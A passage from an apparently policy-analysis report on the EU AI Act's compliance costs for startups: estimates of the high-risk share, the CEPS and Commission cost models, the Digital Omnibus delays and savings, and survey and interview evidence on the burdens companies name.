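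The Institute also found that high-risk startups had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €8.7 million for those with transparency obligations and €5.7 million for low-risk ones. A few very large sums increase these averages, and the medians were between €1.4 million and €2.4 million. The Institute concludes that funding does not yet reflect compliance costs.

We can learn little from this about how investors respond to the Act, because the data are from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, and include all the capital a startup has ever raised. Investors had known about the proposal for three years by then, but older funding could easily hide a recent change. The medians are more useful for judging what a startup can afford. The CEPS study's first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of 50 without a QMS would be roughly 9% to 22% of all the money a startup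 with median funding had raised.

### Why 25% does not refute 5% to 15%

The Commission's estimate and the appliedAI Institute for Europe's figure measure different things. The Commission estimated the share of all AI applications that are high-risk, including those of large companies and public bodies. The Institute counted startups, and it rated a startup as high-risk if at least one of its products was. The Institute says that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups, and that may be true.

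The startups in the study have about four uses of AI each. If each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, the share of high-risk uses would be between 6% and 7%, within the Commission's range. If all of their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The Institute classified every use but reports only the highest class for each startup, so the true share could be anywhere between these two estimates.

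The 25% figure is more useful to startups, because a company needs a QMS as soon as one of its products is high-risk, even if its other products are not.

The Institute also left out an exemption that could lower the share. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, requires at least one of four conditions:

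- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, give examples of preparatory work, including indexing and searching files and translating documents. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance at work. A tool that ranks job applicants by suitability would therefore almost certainly remain high-risk, while one that only translates their documents might be exempt.

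To use the exemption, a provider has to document why it applies before launch and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the assessment. The exemption doesn't cover medical devices or other products under Annex I. The Institute ignored it because there was no official guidance at the time (the Commission published draft guidelines only in May 2026). Nobody has measured how many startups it would help.

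The Institute did not expect the Digital Omnibus to change its results much, because it understood the law to adjust deadlines but not the classification rules. But the adopted law's narrower definition of a safety component could remove some Annex I products from the high-risk class. Both omissions suggest that 25.4% is somewhat too high under the current law, although the unclear cases could raise the figure.

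### What the share does to the total cost

The CEPS study assumes that 10% of systems are high-risk, and its total of €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025 rises in proportion to that share.

| Source of the share | What it counts | High-risk share | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's assumption | All AI applications | 5% to 15% | €2.2 to €6.6 billion† |
| CEPS study's assumption | All AI systems | 10% | €4.4 billion |
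| appliedAI | Systems for company functions | 18% | €8 billion† |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | Startups, by riskiest product | 25% | €11 billion† |
| Hauer and colleagues | German AI projects | 31% | €14 billion† |
| Liebl and Klein | Startups, by main product | 33% | €15 billion† |

† Own arithmetic.

The higher totals show how much the estimate depends on the high-risk share, but they are not good forecasts. They apply percentages from startups and a self-selected database to all AI investment in the EU, most of which may come from companies with different products. They also keep the CEPS study's other assumptions. Even so, a share of 33% produces less than half of Mueller's €31 billion. About 70% of AI systems would have to be high-risk to reach his figure by this method, which is more than appliedAI found even when it counted every unclear case as high-risk.

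## What has been observed since the Act became law

Companies can report what a duty costs only once they have to fulfil it, and the most expensive duties in the Act do not apply yet. Its rules take effect in this order:

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, and a duty to ensure "AI literacy", meaning that staff know enough to use AI properly |
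| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency obligations |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic content by systems launched before August 2026, and a ban on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
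| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that set out how to meet the duties in practice were late. It had requested the standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states had also failed to appoint their supervisory authorities on time.

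Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament's announcement, *AI Act: deal on simplification measures, ban on “nudifier” apps*, also gives the missing standards as a reason for the delay. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of the standards, with a final deadline. The legislators instead chose fixed dates, which let companies plan but require them to comply even if the standards are late again.

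A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could delay compliance costs for some startups, but it will help less if they rework their products often, as young companies tend to do.

### Money already spent

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, said there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs" because most of the Act did not yet apply. So officials surveyed members of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, for two weeks in September 2025 and received 44 responses. About 11 came from companies with fewer than ten employees, 11 from companies with 10 to 249 and 21 from companies with more than 750. These companies had thought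 about compliance more than most, but they also had an interest in the simplification that the Commission was preparing.

AI literacy is the only duty for which the survey produced figures on money already spent. Of the respondents, 54% had incurred extra costs because they did not know what the duty required, although they were already training their staff. When asked for the yearly amount, 36% estimated up to €10,000, 17% between €10,000 and €50,000, and 8% more than €100,000. The percentages fit 36 respondents, so the last group is three companies. The results are not broken down by company size, and respondents chose their estimates from a list instead of reporting figures from company accounts.

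The Commission's 2021 estimate does not include the literacy duty, because legislators added it during the negotiations. Most respondents who named a figure for the duty's cost put it far below the six-figure sums that the CEPS study gives for a QMS.

Notified bodies' fees are also hard to observe, because nobody has to buy a conformity assessment under the Act before December 2027. The Omnibus may make assessors easier to find. Bodies already authorised under laws such as the medical device rules can, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in products those laws cover, and they have until 28 January 2028 to apply for authorisation under the Act. If product law lets a manufacturer follow harmonised standards instead of hiring a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI, but only if standards or official specifications cover all the AI requirements.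 This is another reason late standards could cost money.

### The Commission's estimated savings

The European Commission expected its version of the Omnibus to save €297 million to €433 million a year:

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk duties until standards are ready | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
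| Supervise more systems centrally | 62 fewer public posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documentation for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

More than half the total comes from the literacy duty, even at the upper end of the range. The €1,000 figure is the officials' own judgement. They thought the survey overstated the average because large companies have more staff to train. If the true figure were €500 or €2,000, the saving would be €111 million or €446 million. The calculation also leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which includes many startups.

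Under the adopted law, companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Registration also remains, with fewer details to enter. The savings calculated for ending these two duties therefore do not apply, although the softer versions may save something.

The 34% estimate of how much more compliance would cost without harmonised standards comes from the AI Pact survey. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% could not give a figure. The average is 34% if the first group is counted as 80%, the next two at their midpoints, and the last as zero. Without the last group, the average is 57% and the saving rises to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages fit a sample of 15 or 30 companies, which is very small for an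 EU-wide estimate.

The officials applied the 34% to an amount from the 2021 impact assessment. They also took the cost of documentation from that assessment, and still assumed that 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk. The estimated savings depend on the earlier cost estimates, so they cannot confirm those estimates.

The officials did change one input, the cost of an hour of work. They set it at €40, noting that the average labour cost in the sector had been €37.19 in 2020. The CEPS study had used €32. At €40 an hour, its 343 hours of work would cost about €13,700 instead of €11,000. This supports the experts who thought the wage too low, but the change adds less than a tenth to the total of €29,277.

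The table includes no monetary figure for the most important change for startups. The Act originally let only companies with fewer than ten employees simplify parts of the QMS requirement, and the Omnibus extends this to all SMEs. The Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit. If each saved €10,000, the total would be €70 million, 28 times the saving on documentation. The actual saving depends on which parts of the QMS the Commission allows companies to simplify. Companies with partner or linked enterprises cannot use the option, which may exclude some startups partly owned by a larger company.

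News reports made the benefit to small companies look larger than it was. Eunews (2025) reported that measures for SMEs and small mid-caps, such as simpler technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. That figure almost exactly matches the combined AI literacy and documentation savings, and 99% of it comes from AI literacy. The remaining €2.5 million would go to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category, because SMEs already had the right to simplified documentation.

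The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives a larger figure of €5 billion in savings by 2029, but this covers the whole package of changes to digital law. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's digital and AI omnibus*, a critical analysis published during negotiations, calls the projected savings an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation" and doubts that many of the changes would reduce compliance costs at all. The criticism of the calculation is justified for the AI part of the package.

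### The burdens companies name

Companies complain more about unclear requirements than about the cost of meeting them. In the Commission's public consultation, 62 companies that develop AI, or 77.5% of those that answered, named the lack of standards and guidance as a main obstacle. Uncertainty about which rules applied to them came second, with 52 replies. In a separate panel of SMEs, 30% named uncertainty about the rules, 18% access to standards and guidance, and 12% a lack of resources. These answers are about difficulties rather than costs, but a company that does not know whether its product is high-risk can hardly estimate what compliance will cost.

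Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, mostly lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*. They chose people from companies of various sizes and from civil society to capture a range of views, so the results cannot show how common any view is. The interviewees were broadly positive about the Act. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is its overlap with other EU laws.

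N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with the risk management rules that German banks already follow. N26 was complaining about duplication, but if it can reuse the work, 90% is also a business-as-usual factor, much higher than the 50% that the CEPS study allowed for its most data-intensive sector. Whether the overlap raises or lowers the cost depends on whether authorities accept the same documents for both sets of rules. A startup that sells hiring software doesn't have to follow banking rules, so it has no such work to reuse.

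The head of compliance at Tiplu told Hacker and colleagues that human oversight was the only "really new" element in the Act. This casts some doubt on the Commission's 2021 estimate, which left human oversight out of the provider's costs.

Another interviewee, Julia Hoxha, who runs Zana Technologies, said a startup making a high-risk device has to hire a regulatory officer "from day one". This supports the CEPS study's assumption of a full-time post. But medical device law already imposes demanding requirements on such products, so the officer's salary cannot be attributed to the AI Act alone.

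In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a legal analysis for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) examined overlaps between the Act and other EU digital laws but did not measure spending. For example, some deployers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights under the AI Act and its effect on data protection under EU privacy law, covering similar ground under different procedures. High-risk systems may also have to meet cybersecurity requirements under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a newer law on digital products. Graux and colleagues find many of the duties reasonable on their own but warn that the combination may burden startups more than multinationals.

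The Omnibus deals with some of this. Deployers can now reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and the AI Act now restates the rule that certain products meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. AI in machinery moves to the machinery law, but the Commission has to add equivalent requirements there by August 2028, and much of the cost may therefore remain.

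Most of these burdens were missing from the 2021 models, or the models treated them differently:

| Burden | Treatment in the 2021 models |
|---|---|
| Finding out which rules apply | Not counted; the CEPS study also excluded outside legal advice |
| Late standards | Not counted; the Commission's yearly total assumed that standards would be available |
| Overlapping laws | Mostly treated as a saving, because companies would already have done part of the work |
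| AI literacy | Not counted; legislators added the duty later |
| Waiting for a notified body | Not counted, though the CEPS study called lost income a major cost |
| Documentation | Counted, at €4,390 per system in the CEPS study |
| A person responsible for compliance | Counted in the CEPS study, at €62,400 a year; left out of the Commission's total |

Official guidance could reduce the first of these costs, because it should help founders classify their products with less paid advice. The Commission was due to issue practical guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish its draft on high-risk classification until 19 May. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a client memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, covers that draft and another on the transparency obligations. The drafts can still change. Guidelines explain the categories but cannot add or remove any, and the EU's Court of Justice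 ultimately decides what the law means.

The Omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component will leave some cases unclear. A feature that only adds convenience counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, so providers will have to work out what happens when it fails.

### Disagreement about the size of the burden

Some participants in the Commission's consultations thought that companies were exaggerating the role of regulation. At a meeting on data policy in July 2025, a consumer organisation cited a European Investment Bank survey in which companies ranked regulation fourth among their obstacles, behind a shortage of skilled workers in first place and energy costs in second. The organisation added that one EU law can simplify business by replacing many different national ones. The survey dates from 2024 and asked about regulation in general, so it is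 weak evidence about startups with high-risk AI. But it suggests that reducing compliance costs would leave bigger problems unsolved.

There was also little demand to scrap the Act. In the Commission's call for evidence, groups of all kinds wanted targeted changes rather than a major overhaul. Consumer groups warned that delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. An interviewee told Hacker and colleagues about a similar problem, in which companies that take the Act seriously spend a lot on understanding it while others ignore it because nobody enforces it yet. A delay saves money for companies that have not started complying, but it prolongs the disadvantage of those that have.

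SMEunited, an association that represents small businesses, supported the delay. Its president argued that SMEs needed clear rules and suitable tools before starting work on compliance (EUbusiness, *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness*, 2025). Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the wider simplification programme too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

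### Investment and relocation

The interviews contain some signs of the harm that founders and investors predicted in 2022. Some companies told Hacker and colleagues that they limit or avoid high-risk AI even when they lose business by doing so. Interviewees also described longer development times and customers who turn to large providers because they expect those providers to comply. The CEPS study had warned in 2021 that newcomers might stay out of regulated uses, and some of the companies interviewed said they were already doing so before the duties applied. Compliance cost models don't capture this effect because a company that abandons a product spends nothing on making it compliant.

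There is less evidence about investors. Interviewees said that some funders regard AI companies as too risky or too complicated under the new rules, but Hacker and colleagues give no amounts and name no failed deals. They sort the answers by consequence, and moving abroad is not one of the categories. Some startups may still have left, because 15 interviews could easily miss them.

Graux and colleagues cite the EU's lag in AI investment as a reason to worry about the combined burden of its digital laws, not as an effect of the Act. The funding data in the 2026 study of German startups are too old to show an effect. If newer data showed a fall in total AI investment, that would not prove that the Act was the cause, since interest rates, energy prices and the supply of skilled workers also affect funding. A better test would compare startups that build high-risk systems with similar ones that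 do not, before and after the rules became clear.
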